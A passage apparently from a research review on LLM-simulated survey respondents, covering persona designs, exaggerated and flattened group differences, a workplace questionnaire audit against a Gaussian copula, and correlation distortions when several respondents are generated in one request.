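This problem depends on the model. Raising the temperature left Gemma's reliability at 90% of the human level and barely improved its correlation error. GPT-6.1-Sol's answers were at least as reliable as human ones.

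### Personas with stable differences

Bang and colleagues propose giving simulated people lasting differences instead of random ones. Their *latent-predisposition personas* add traits that the survey never measured, drawn at random without looking at the respondent's answers. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a level of political engagement, which is high for 25% of personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%. The prompt tells a low-engagement persona that it rarely follows politics and forms its opinions issue by issue.
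2. Rate six values, such as tradition, security and personal achievement, as not very, somewhat or very important. These ratings are independent of party, so they give members of the same party different reasons for their opinions.
3. For each issue, draw a deviation from people with similar politics. The prompt might say that a liberal Democrat is noticeably more conservative than such people on taxes. Highly engaged personas get no deviations. Medium-engagement personas are "about the same" as their political peers on 48% of issues, and low-engagement personas on 19%.
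4. Sharpen the answers. The researcher reads the model's probability for each option, raises it to the power 1/0.15 and rescales the results to sum to one. A 60–40 split becomes about 94–6, so the persona gives nearly the same answer every time.
5. Calibrate the answers to each question so that their distribution matches published survey results, either overall or within each party.

Bang and colleagues compared all the methods at 90% of human reliability so that none could gain by answering randomly. The new personas had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations of the two open-weight models and three surveys, although the researchers had tuned the design only on Qwen and half of the ten-day panel. For Qwen on that panel, the error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative. The smallest difference was for Gemma on the spending survey, where the error was 0.54 compared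 with 0.60, and the new personas did better in only 76% of resamples. Longer prompts do not explain the improvement, because when Bang and colleagues replaced the new traits with hobbies and daily routines, Qwen's error was 2.10, compared with 1.68 for the full method at the same sharpening.

The errors are still larger than those between two human samples. The method also requires the researcher to name every issue in advance. When a test with Qwen stated deviations for only three of the five issues, correlations involving the other two stayed at 1.53 times the human level. Sharpening requires answer probabilities, which were not available for GPT-6.1-Sol. That model also applied each stated deviation to every question on the issue, which made answers within an issue twice as correlated as humans' answers. With calibration by party, it did worse than the best alternative, at 2.22 against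 1.91.

A more basic limit is that the deviations are random, so they can restore a realistic amount of disagreement among Democrats but contain no information about which Democrats are conservative on taxes. Bang and colleagues say that a simulated public is no substitute for a survey.

### Flattening and caricature

Chen and colleagues present their result as the opposite of a common worry, that models flatten groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argued that models do this. According to Ziaei's summary of their finding in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), models that answer as members of an identity group reduce the diversity within it to a stereotype. A caricature instead exaggerates the differences between groups. Both claims can be true, because one concerns variance within groups and the other concerns variance between them.

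*Answering the persona, not the person* measured both parts. Its authors built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, giving each person's country, nine facts about their life and 21 personal values. They put 15 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, one per call, then used the persona to predict the answers of the models and of the matched humans. In this table, 1 is the total variance of the human answers:

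| | Explained by the persona | Unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Both models caricatured the people they simulated, with persona-driven variance 3.2 times the human level for Gemini and 2.4 times for GPT-5-mini. They also flattened them. The remaining variance, which includes differences between people who share a profile, was 32% of the human level for Gemini and 18% for GPT-5-mini. Some of the unexplained human variance is measurement error, but for a typical question, error would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variance in human answers to close the gap with GPT-5-mini.

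η² can be too high because the groups are too far apart or because answers within each group vary too little. Suppose the variance between groups is 0.1 and the variance within them is 0.9, so that η² is 10%. If a model keeps the group means correct but cuts the variance within groups to 0.1, η² rises to 50%. The stereotyping index therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of the actual gaps between groups. The segment-targeting test and the party gaps in the ten-day panel both show that the groups were too far apart.

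Models can also understate the differences between personas. On interest in politics, these differences produced about half as much variance in Gemini's answers as in human ones, and about a quarter as much in GPT-5-mini's. Gemini answered "quite interested" for 80% of personas and GPT-5-mini for 89%, compared with 33% of real people.

### Possible causes

One proposed cause is that the persona is the model's only information about the person. Real people with the same profile differ in their experiences, friends and moods, none of which are in the prompt. This can explain flattening but is not enough to explain caricature. If a model always gave the average answer of real people with a given profile, it would have no unexplained variance, but its persona-driven variance would be only about 0.19.

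More information about the people being simulated helps if it is the right kind. Ziaei cites a study in which agents built from two-hour interviews reproduced people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, built personas from public records of people's behaviour. Personas built from data from unrelated subjects rarely did better than those built from basic demographics, mainly because the people in the data did not match the target population. Personas built from earlier answers to the same kind of survey worked better as the number of answers grew.

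Another candidate is *post-training*, in which developers take a base model that has only learned to continue text and train it to follow instructions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to pick one of two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It picked the more likely option in all 200 calls. When they had it answer each opinion question 50 times as the same persona, it gave the same answer every time for 57% of the persona–question pairs.

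To trace the cause, Jang and colleagues tested each released stage of the OLMo-2 model. The total variation distance between the distribution they requested and the one the model produced was 0.24 for the base model and rose at each of three post-training stages, reaching 0.44. They also took the change that instruction tuning makes to a model's weights and added it to the base model in increasing amounts, and the error grew with the amount. In another model family, further training on text without instructions did not increase the error. This is good evidence that instruction tuning itself narrows the answers, although the base models also sampled poorly when there were five options.

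Answers that vary too little within groups can exaggerate the differences between groups as well as erase them. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy. A model that always gives each group's most likely answer turns this into 100% and 0%, and the variance explained by group rises from 1% to 100%. If the most likely answer is the same in both groups, the difference disappears, much as it did for interest in politics.

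In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions. The base models shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats, Republicans and Protestants to about 70% of their real size. The post-trained versions roughly doubled them, even at a temperature of 1.5. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model answers as an assistant playing a role, which filters every persona through one character, but they note that a general loss of randomness might explain the result equally well.

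Narrow sampling is probably not the whole cause, because over-determination can persist when a model states probabilities instead of choosing an answer. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, switching to probabilities cut the larger Llama model's median index on the WVS from 0.136 to 0.054. Sonnet 4.6's median index hardly changed on the WVS, from 0.107 to 0.103, and rose on the GSS from 0.081 to 0.104. Sonnet seems to give these traits too much weight, which better sampling would not correct.

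Using base models instead creates other problems. Ziaei tested successive versions of Llama 3.1 70B on World Values Survey questions from 12 countries. The base model's answers varied too much, with a standard deviation 1.22 times that of human answers. Its accuracy was 50.3%, below the 52.6% achieved by always giving each question's most common answer. Instruction tuning cut the standard deviation to 0.59 times the human one and raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that base models gave many more invalid answers.

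Higher temperatures did not restore the lost spread in the two models Ziaei tested after further tuning on survey answers. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 moved one model from 0.50 to 0.51 times the human standard deviation and the other from 0.62 to 0.65. This may be because temperature has little effect on a model that is nearly certain of its answer. In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o favoured one option so strongly that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, when the maximum was 2. Raising the temperature has more effect on a less certain model, but it makes the model's answers inconsistent.

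A third explanation is that models infer associations that are absent. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) described two animal communities, one with 18 good deeds out of 26 and the other with 9 out of 13. Although the proportions are identical, nine models chose a teammate from the smaller community only 15% of the time on average, compared with 46% for human participants. This is weak evidence about surveys because the experiment involved no personas or opinions, and a cautious chooser might reasonably prefer the community with the longer record.

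The European study offers more direct evidence because it shows which parts of the persona the models used, and they relied heavily on details that resembled the question. When the question was whether children should learn obedience, the persona's attitude to following rules accounted for 67% of the predictable variance in GPT-5-mini's answers. The whole persona produced 1.2 times as much variance on that question as the total among real people, whose own profiles explained only 0.23 of that total. The association between valuing rules and valuing obedience is real, but the model made it far too strong.

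Removing the influential details only partly helps. Withholding the three strongest ones for each question left about half of the persona-driven variance, and GPT-5-mini relied on a few of the remaining details. When only the strongest was withheld, the second strongest became the most influential on 13 of the 15 questions. A researcher who deletes party from a persona to stop it dominating the answers may find that ideology or religion takes its place.

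## A workplace psychology questionnaire answered by 37 models

An opinion poll often measures an attitude with a single question. Psychologists who study something they cannot observe directly, such as engagement at work, ask a series of related questions, called *items*, and average the answers. The series is a *scale*, and many scales have *subscales* for different aspects of the same trait. The average means something only if the items go together in the expected way, so psychologists check the dependence structure before they use the scores. They commonly look at:

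- *Reliability*: whether the items agree about who scores high and who scores low. The usual measure, *Cronbach's alpha*, rises with the number of items and with the average correlation between them. It is 0 when the items are unrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated.
- *Factor structure*: which items form clusters. Items should correlate more strongly with others on their own subscale than with items on a different one.
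- *Mediation*: whether one variable affects another through a third. For example, a positive attitude to change might improve performance by making an employee more engaged. The *indirect effect* is the product of the two links in this chain.

### The comparison with a Gaussian copula

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, ran these checks on synthetic respondents. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees, who answered 68 items in spring 2020. The items form 12 subscales covering work performance, work engagement and attitudes to organisational change. Employees with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and more engaged employees rated their own performance higher. These two links were 0.42 and 0.39, which gives an indirect effect of 0.16 of attitudes on performance, through engagement.

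For 100 of these employees, the researchers gave 37 models a profile with eleven facts, including age, gender, education, job role and how relevant recent changes at work were to the person. The models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered all 68 items in one call. They never saw the person's real answers.

The researchers scored each synthetic sample from 0 to 1 on its similarity to the data from all 263 people. The score gives 25% of the weight to the distribution of answers to each item, 25% to the pattern of correlations between items, 20% to Cronbach's alpha, 20% to the indirect effect and 10% to differences between demographic groups. The researchers also scored five statistical baselines that use no language model. The simplest draws each answer independently from that item's distribution. The most important is a Gaussian copula, which reproduces each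 item's distribution and the correlations between items.

| Source of the answers | Total score | Item distributions | Correlation pattern | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 people | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| MiniMax M3, the best model | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the weakest model | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
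| Independent draws for each item | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The copula contains no information about the 100 people it stands in for, or about work, psychology or the Lithuanian language. Yet a researcher with 163 completed questionnaires could use it instead of a language model and do as well as the best model, which scored 0.81. A comparison of language models alone would not have shown this.

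One objection is that the copula was fitted to human answers, while the models were given only profiles. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė built a copula that also used the profiles, but its score did not improve on people whose answers were not used to fit it. So the models did not score poorly simply because the copula had an easier task given the same facts. But a researcher with no human answers cannot fit a copula, so the comparison matters most to those who have a pilot sample or could afford one.

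### Limits of the score

Whether the copula or the best model ranks higher depends on the weights. When the researchers gave more weight to the indirect effect and group differences, MiniMax M3 scored 0.80 and the copula 0.70. But the indirect effect is an unreliable basis for ranking. Independent draws, which contain no relationships, score 0.67 on it because an effect of 0 is only 0.16 from the human value. MiniMax M3 also scored higher on it than the real answers of the people it was simulating.

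A follow-up by the same researchers, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), tested how well the score works with samples of 100. It used the real answers of the 100 profiled people as the reference and compared them with other samples of 100 real employees. These samples scored 0.79 on average. Eight models scored higher, and the best reached 0.84. The score therefore cannot rank the best models against real people at this sample size.

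The models' answers still differed from human ones. On item distributions alone, the second human samples scored 0.99 and no model scored above 0.90. In the original audit, simple classifiers also separated every model's respondents from real ones almost perfectly, with a median score of 0.99 where 0.5 is chance, but they could not separate the copula's respondents from real ones.

The human sample is also small and unusual. Šarkauskaitė recruited the participants through personal and professional networks during Lithuania's first Covid lockdown, and 76% of them were women. The results may not carry over to other populations or questionnaires.

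The figures here are corrected from the audit's first version, which put the best model slightly ahead of the copula, at 0.71 to 0.69. That version did not reverse the models' answers to 13 negatively worded items, such as "I usually resist new ideas", before comparing them with human answers. It also left the item distributions out of the copula's total.

### What the errors cost an analyst

The models' answers varied too little from item to item. The standard deviation of a respondent's answers across the 68 items averaged 1.19 points for humans and 0.79 for synthetic respondents, who chose the middle of the scale more often and the ends less often.

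The item "I don't like changes" shows how this affects differences between people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had each model answer it 20 times for each of 30 people. GPT-5.4-mini's average was 1.99 on the five-point scale, close to the human average of 2.07, but it answered 2 in 552 of 560 valid attempts. Gemini 3 Flash's answers varied realistically between people (standard deviation 0.95, against 0.83 among humans), but it assigned the high and low answers to the wrong people. Its answers correlated at −0.94 with how relevant the person had said recent changes were, and at −0.10 with the person's real answers. Among all 263 employees, the correlation between relevance and disliking change was only −0.14.

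An analyst who used such data to predict performance from attitudes and engagement would usually do badly. A regression fitted to 70% of the human sample explained 28% of the variance in performance among the remaining 30%. Regressions fitted to synthetic respondents had a mean R squared of −0.14 on the same people. A negative value means that the predictions were worse than giving everyone the average. (This test penalises wrong averages as well as wrong relationships, and the models' answers averaged about half a point too low, so relationships may not account for the whole loss.)

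Qwen 3.7 Plus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 matched the human result. But the similarity score was a poor predictor of which models would match. MiniMax M3 had the highest score but an R squared of −0.24. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest R squared, at −1.79. Attitudes and performance correlated at 0.75 in its data and 0.37 among humans, so the regression gave attitudes far too much weight.

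The models were better at reproducing the direction of known relationships. The indirect effect of attitudes on performance was positive for 36 of the 37 models, as it was for humans, but its median size was 0.42, more than twice the human value. The models also did not exaggerate differences between job roles the way they often exaggerate differences between political parties. Changing only the job role in a profile shifted the answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46 between managers and other employees.

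Getting the direction right is less impressive if a model also produces effects that are not evident in human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven other chains whose indirect effects were small and not significant among humans. In the pooled answers of all 37 models, four of the seven were significant and larger than 0.10. In one of these four, the indirect effect of beliefs about change on work task performance, through feelings about change, was 0.05 among humans and 0.23 in the pooled data.

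Pooling may exaggerate the problem, because a sample of 3,673 synthetic respondents makes small effects statistically significant and differences between models can create correlations. Only four models showed that effect in their own data. Still, the median model produced two of the seven false effects and GPT-5.4-mini produced six, while the copula produced none. A researcher looking for new causal chains in synthetic data could easily find one that does not exist.

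### Why reliability looks too good

Unrealistic data can look better than real data on a reliability check. Cronbach's alpha was higher for synthetic respondents than for humans in 79% of the comparisons between a model and a subscale. For *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation of *r*, it is

α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Suppose a scale has six items, each with a variance of 1. Of this, 0.4 comes from the trait they share and 0.6 from things specific to the item, such as how a person reads the question. Any two items then have a correlation of 0.4, and alpha is 0.80. In a model's answers, the shared variance might be only 0.2 and the specific variance 0.1. The standard deviation of each item then falls to 0.55, but the correlation rises to 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 and alpha to 0.92.

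Two items that correlate at 0.67 are enough for an alpha of 0.80. A researcher who relied on the synthetic data might therefore cut the scale from six items to two, then find that alpha among real people was only 0.57.

Low spread does not inflate reliability by itself, though Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite it as one cause. If the model had cut both kinds of variance by the same proportion, the correlation and alpha would not have changed. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) found nearly this pattern on two scales about PCs and mobile devices. Item and total-score variance both fell to about half the human level, while alpha stayed near 0.94, within 0.02 of the human value.

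Even an unchanged alpha can indicate a problem. When the researchers simulated human answers with the models' narrower range of trait levels, alpha fell by about 0.055, so the models' answers were more consistent than real people's would have been if their traits were equally similar. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of simulated attitudes to retirement, recommends reading alpha alongside the item variances for this reason. High correlations combined with low variances suggest stereotyped people whose answers all move together.

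The same excess coherence makes the subscales harder to tell apart. In the Lithuanian audit, 33% of the pairs of subscales within a scale were too strongly related in the human data to count as separate traits by a common test, compared with an average of 67% for the models. The researchers suggest that a model may turn a profile into one general impression, such as "hardworking", and apply it to every item. Another possibility is that it repeats earlier answers when later items are worded similarly. They did not test either explanation.

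Prompting increased the spread of the answers but did little to improve the relationships between them. Telling six models to use the full scale and vary their answers as a real person would raised the standard deviation of a respondent's answers from 0.82 to 0.99, while the score for the correlation pattern fell from 0.68 to 0.66. Showing the models three real people's answers had almost no effect.

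### The right average correlation in the wrong pattern

The follow-up tested 11 newer generative models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than sampling noise, and it did not score clearly higher in any of the ten. All of these models ran with minimal reasoning, so the results may not hold at other settings.

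It also tested fourteen *decision models*, a new type that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of writing an answer. These came closer than generative models to the human level of correlation. The average correlation between items was 0.22 among all 263 people and 0.25 among the 100 whose profiles the models received. The median of this average was 0.28 across decision models and 0.36 across generative ones.

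But an average correlation can be right even when the pattern of correlations is wrong. Suppose six items form two subscales of three. If items on the same subscale correlate at 0.5 and items on different subscales at 0.1, the average over all 15 pairs is 0.26. The average is also 0.26 if every pair correlates at 0.26, but then the items don't form separate subscales.

Most decision models made an error of this kind. Among humans, correlations within a subscale were on average 0.16 higher than correlations between subscales. The gap was smaller for 13 of the 14 decision models, and for two it was only 0.02. The profile mostly set a general level for each simulated person, which moved nearly all of that person's answers in the same direction. Generative models usually kept the gap but made all the correlations too strong.

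Decision models give probabilities, which a researcher can turn into answers by rounding the expected answer or by drawing an answer at random using the probabilities. This choice involves a trade-off between marginals and relationships. For a model called Jev 1.13, switching from rounding to random draws raised the score for item distributions from 0.77 to 0.91 but cut the score for the correlation pattern from 0.66 to 0.35. Correlations suffer because each item gets its own random draw, so only the profile links a person's answers. The same trade-off appeared in all fourteen models.

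The profile can account for little of that link. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression to the profiles and answers of the other 163 employees and used it to predict how the 100 would answer. Its predictions were only 1.0% more accurate than using the overall answer frequencies for everyone. Much of the correlation between real people's answers must therefore come from differences that the profile does not record. Synthetic respondents can reproduce it only if the model adds such differences, which is also why Bang and colleagues gave their personas random traits. On this interpretation, generative models add differences that are too uniform across items, while decision models add too few.

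### Believing and sharing misinformation

Believing a claim and being willing to share it are closely related but different. People sometimes share a claim they doubt, perhaps because it is entertaining or signals their loyalties, and many who believe a claim never share it. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) tested whether models preserve this distinction. They used surveys about health misinformation (486 Americans), climate misinformation (377 Americans) and political claims about the pandemic (708 South Koreans). Models including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4.1 received profiles covering respondents' demographics, attitudes, media habits and the people they talked to, then rated belief and willingness to share in separate prompts.

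| | Health | Climate | Pandemic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between belief and sharing, humans | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between belief and sharing, simulated | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variance in belief explained by the profile, humans | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Variance in belief explained by the profile, simulated | 83% | 76% | 74% |

Belief and sharing were so closely linked in the simulated responses that they were almost a single trait. The models did not see their answer to one question when answering the other, so the link must come from how they used the profile. Changing the order of the profile or summarising its contents made little difference.

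These figures probably overstate the error of any single model. Choi and colleagues calculated them after averaging the answers of 13 combinations of model and prompting style, which removes random variation and so raises both correlations and variance explained. The human figures come from one set of answers per person, and those answers include that person's inconsistency.

Averaging less easily explains which parts of the profile predicted belief and sharing. Among humans, both attitudes and social networks helped predict them. In the simulated data, attitudes and media habits were the main predictors, and removing the network information reduced the regressions' accuracy little or not at all. A researcher using the simulated respondents to study how misinformation spreads would conclude that a person's social contacts hardly matter.

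Choi and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' written reasoning and in the open training data of one model family, OLMo. The reasoning often mentioned trust in science and political leaning but seldom networks. The training texts often linked misinformation to trust in science, social media use and health literacy. These findings fit the idea that models rely on associations common in text, but the researchers did not test whether changing the training data would change the answers.

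## Generating ten respondents in one request

In the misinformation study, belief and sharing were too closely linked even though the models rated them in separate prompts. Asking for several respondents in one request can strengthen such links further.

Researchers generate ten respondents in one request to save time and money, because each request repeats the instructions, the questions and often some examples. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, put all of one respondent's questions in a single request. This took about 3 seconds and 1,450 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 20 seconds and 4,000 tokens for separate requests. *SCBO* (2026) also groups related questions for the same respondent.

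Other researchers group respondents instead of questions. Robinson (2026) notes in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* that the simulated survey of Silicon Valley developers requested 30 to 50 people at a time. Robinson tested how grouping respondents affects the data.

### Why earlier respondents affect later ones

Language models are *autoregressive*. They write one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything already in the context, which includes the prompt and the model's own output so far. If A₁ to A₁₀ are the answers of ten respondents in one request, the probability of the whole output is

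P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × … × P(A₁₀ | A₁, …, A₉),

where every term also depends on the prompt. The tenth person's answers therefore depend on those of the first nine. In ten separate requests, each person's answers depend only on the prompt.

Real respondents do not usually hear each other's answers. A simulation of independent people should therefore give the same results, apart from chance variation, however the researcher divides the respondents among requests. Autoregressive generation does not guarantee this.

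### One respondent per request or ten

Robinson took 2,000 people from the European Social Survey, 100 from each of 20 countries. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, received ten facts about each person, such as education, marital status and whether the person had voted. They also received three examples that paired other people's profiles with their real answers. The models then generated 19 numbers per person, including income, happiness, age and trust in institutions.

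Each model simulated the same people one at a time and ten at a time, in three runs. The profiles, examples, questions and temperature stayed the same. For each of the 171 pairs of the 19 variables, Robinson calculated the correlation among people in the same country. The comparison group was 19,896 other real respondents.

| | Humans | Qwen, one per request | Qwen, ten per request | Llama, one per request | Llama, ten per request |
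|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength of a correlation, ignoring its sign | 0.193 | 0.360 | 0.459 | 0.355 | 0.596 |
| Correlation error | – | 0.183 | 0.278 | 0.187 | 0.415 |

Putting ten people in a request instead of one raised correlation error by 48–58% for Qwen and 114–127% for Llama, depending on the run. The correlations were already too strong with one person per request, as in other persona studies. Assuming that every correlation was zero would give an error of 0.193, about the same as the one-person data and much lower than the ten-person data.

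Almost all of the error in the ten-person data came from correlations that were too strong. Llama's were too strong by 0.403 on average, out of an error of 0.415. When Robinson ranked the 171 pairs by their correlation, both models' rankings agreed closely with the human one, with a rank correlation of about 0.87. A researcher could therefore use the data to learn which variables are most closely related, but not to estimate how strong those relationships are.

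The error grew steadily with the number of people in a request. A repeat of the experiment also included requests for two and five people:

| Respondents per request | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation error, Qwen | 0.184 | 0.210 | 0.251 | 0.277 |
| Correlation error, Llama | 0.184 | 0.270 | 0.365 | 0.410 |

Robinson ran a regression predicting trust in the police from four variables. Generating ten people per request instead of one made the coefficient for satisfaction with democracy less accurate and the coefficient for happiness more accurate. For satisfaction with democracy, the coefficient was 0.339 among real people, 0.435 in Qwen's data with one person per request, and 0.593 with ten. For happiness, the corresponding figures were 0.154, 0.230 and 0.169.

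Invalid outputs complicate the comparison slightly. Robinson discarded all ten people in a request if any answer was missing or out of range. Three of the six main ten-person runs lost 2% or 2.5% of their respondents this way, and the lost answers may have differed from the rest. However, the same increase in error appeared in the other three runs and in the repeat experiment, where software enforced the output format and at least 99% of the ten-person answers were valid.

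The increase also remained when Robinson set the temperature to 0.5 and when Robinson removed an instruction to preserve realistic variation between people. At a temperature of 1.5, the increase remained for Llama, but only about half of Qwen's ten-person requests on this survey were valid.

Results for other kinds of data were less uniform. On 800 adults from an American health survey, the error rose by 56% for Qwen and 54% for Llama. On 800 employed adults in Massachusetts, Qwen's error more than doubled, from 0.090 to 0.214, but Llama's rose in some runs and fell in others. Every ten-person run on the Massachusetts data lost more than 1% of its respondents.

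The controlled experiments cover only these two models, but a looser comparison suggests that Claude Opus 5 may behave similarly. In its data, the correlation between income and trust in the police was 0.37 with 50 people per request and 0.26 with one, compared with 0.06 among real people. The two sets of profiles differed, so request size may not explain the difference between 0.37 and 0.26.

### Better marginals, worse correlations

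Requests for ten people produced more accurate marginals than requests for one. Robinson measured marginal error by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the average distance that the generated values would have to move to match the human distribution. On half of the European profiles, Llama's marginal error fell from 0.64 human standard deviations with one person per request to 0.49 with ten, and Qwen's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Both models' marginals also improved on the health and work data. Someone who compared the data one column at a time would therefore prefer the larger requests, even though these usually produced less accurate correlations.

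A likely reason for the better marginals is that a model can use its earlier answers to balance later ones. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 random numbers from each of 15 distributions, either in one response or in 1,000 separate requests. In one test, the number should have been 1 with 70% probability and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o's share of 1s was almost exactly right in a single response but off by 31 percentage points in separate requests, much as it was when Jang and colleagues gave the model a 70–30 choice. With separate requests, ten of the 11 models failed a statistical test on all 15 distributions. Single responses were better, but even the best model passed on only 40% of the distributions.

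*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) gives a clue to how this balancing works. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro drew digits from 0 to 9 with all its earlier draws in the prompt. The overall frequencies were reasonably even, but each new digit tended to be far from the previous one. The model improved the marginal distribution by making its draws depend on one another.

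Such balancing does not necessarily preserve relationships between variables. Zhao and colleagues also asked three models for 1,000 pairs of numbers, X and Y, with a correlation of 0.5. In a single response, all three gave Y an acceptable marginal distribution, but none got the distribution of Y right among pairs where X was positive. With separate requests, the marginal distribution of Y was worse for all three. The distribution of Y when X was positive was better for one model, worse for another and about the same for the third. These results only partly support a trade-off between marginal and conditional accuracy.

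The trade-off may arise because a model makes each person differ from the previous one on several answers at once. Suppose each answer has a variance of 1 among real people but only 0.4 in the one-person data, of which 0.1 comes from a general tendency that affects every answer and 0.3 is specific to the question. Any two answers then have a correlation of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If contrasts between neighbouring people add 0.2 to the general part, the variance rises to 0.6, closer to the real value, but the correlation also rises, to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

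Some of Robinson's results fit this explanation. In Llama's European data, a single dimension accounted for 42% of the variation across the 19 variables when the model generated one person per request and 67% when it generated ten. In Qwen's health data, the second person in a request tended to be healthier when the first was less healthy. However, these contrasts were smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and Robinson did not assign the first person's answers at random.

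### Swapping the earlier answers

A longer request contains more profiles as well as more answers. To isolate the effect of the answers, Robinson supplied the first nine people's answers and had the model generate only the tenth person's.

In the health version, the nine people had body mass indices of 20, 22, 24 and so on up to 36, and sat for 120, 180, 240 and so on up to 600 minutes a day. One prompt paired the two lists in ascending order, so that sitting time rose with body mass index in a perfect positive correlation. A second prompt reversed the order of the sitting times, which made the correlation perfectly negative. A third arranged the values so that the correlation was zero.

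All three prompts contained the same values, so the marginals were identical. The ten profiles were identical apart from their ID numbers. Only the pairing of the two values changed between the prompts.

Robinson repeated the test with 18 orders of the nine people, so that each value appeared equally often in each position, and with eight combinations of sex and age. A second version used trust in parliament and trust in the courts, with profiles from 20 countries. These are the correlations among the newly generated tenth people:

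| | Positive pairing | Zero pairing | Negative pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, health | 0.963 | 0.182 | −0.670 |
| Qwen, trust | 0.985 | 0.145 | −0.647 |
| Llama, health | 0.837 | undefined | −0.329 |
| Llama, trust | 0.725 | −0.173 | 0.041 |

Because nothing else differed, this shows that the earlier answers can change later correlations, but it doesn't show how. A model might work out the correlation among the nine people and reproduce it, or it might continue each series of numbers separately. If body mass and sitting time both rise from one person to the next, continuing each series produces values that fit the correlation even if the model ignores how the two are related.

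To test this, Robinson removed the differences in average answers between orderings of the nine people. For Qwen on the health data, the correlations changed to 0.933 after positive pairing and −0.296 after negative pairing, so these differences explain only part of the effect.

A perfect correlation among nine people is also unrealistic, so Robinson ran another test with nine people from Qwen's own earlier output, rearranging only their sitting times. The average correlation among the nine was 0.487 originally, 0.047 after the sitting times were shuffled and 0.966 after they were sorted to match body mass. Among the tenth people Qwen then generated, the correlation was 0.445 with the original answers, 0.118 with the shuffled ones and 0.621 with the sorted ones. The effect is smaller than with invented answers but still large. Neither test measures how much of the extra error in ten-person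 requests comes from earlier answers influencing later ones.

### Hiding the earlier answers

If earlier answers distort the correlations in later ones, hiding the earlier answers should reduce the distortion. Robinson tested this on 400 health profiles. Qwen generated the preceding people's answers, then answered for the target person twice, once using the preceding answers as normal and once while Robinson kept them from affecting the model's internal state.

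| Position of the target person | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation error, earlier answers visible | 0.324 | 0.374 | 0.367 |
| Correlation error, earlier answers hidden | 0.213 | 0.210 | 0.197 |

One earlier person's answers were enough to raise the error substantially. A single person's answers cannot show a correlation across people, so the distortion can occur without the model estimating one from several people. In a related test, adding nine other profiles without any earlier answers also raised Qwen's error, from 0.198 to 0.247.

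Hiding the answers increased marginal error. It rose by 8–11% for Qwen in the three positions and by 38% for Llama in the tenth position, although Llama's correlation error there fell from 0.577 to 0.300.

Lower correlation error did not always come with a more realistic pattern of correlations. Llama's score for matching the human pattern fell slightly, from 0.749 to 0.723, so its error fell because its correlations were weaker. For Qwen in the tenth position, the same score rose from 0.848 to 0.894, but the error of 0.197 was still higher than the 0.160 that would result from assuming every correlation to be zero.

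### Correcting the correlations afterwards

A researcher could instead generate ten people at a time and adjust the data later. Robinson's correction resembles replacing the correlation matrix in a Gaussian copula:

1. Simulate a set of people both one at a time and ten at a time.
2. Within each country or demographic group, rank the answers to each question and convert the ranks to positions on a bell curve.
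3. Calculate one correlation matrix for the one-person answers and another for the ten-person answers.
4. Transform new ten-person answers so that their correlations move towards those in the one-person matrix.
5. Convert the results back to ordinary answers, using the marginals of the one-person data.

The correction uses no human answers. Robinson also tried a simpler version that replaces the one-person matrix with the ten-person matrix after multiplying all its correlations by the same number, between 0 and 1. This table compares both with the uncorrected ten-person data:

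| | Correlation error: uncorrected | Full correction | One multiplier | Marginal error: uncorrected | Full correction | Regression error: uncorrected | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, European survey | 0.286 | 0.147 | 0.156 | 0.517 | 0.599 | 0.105 | 0.058 |
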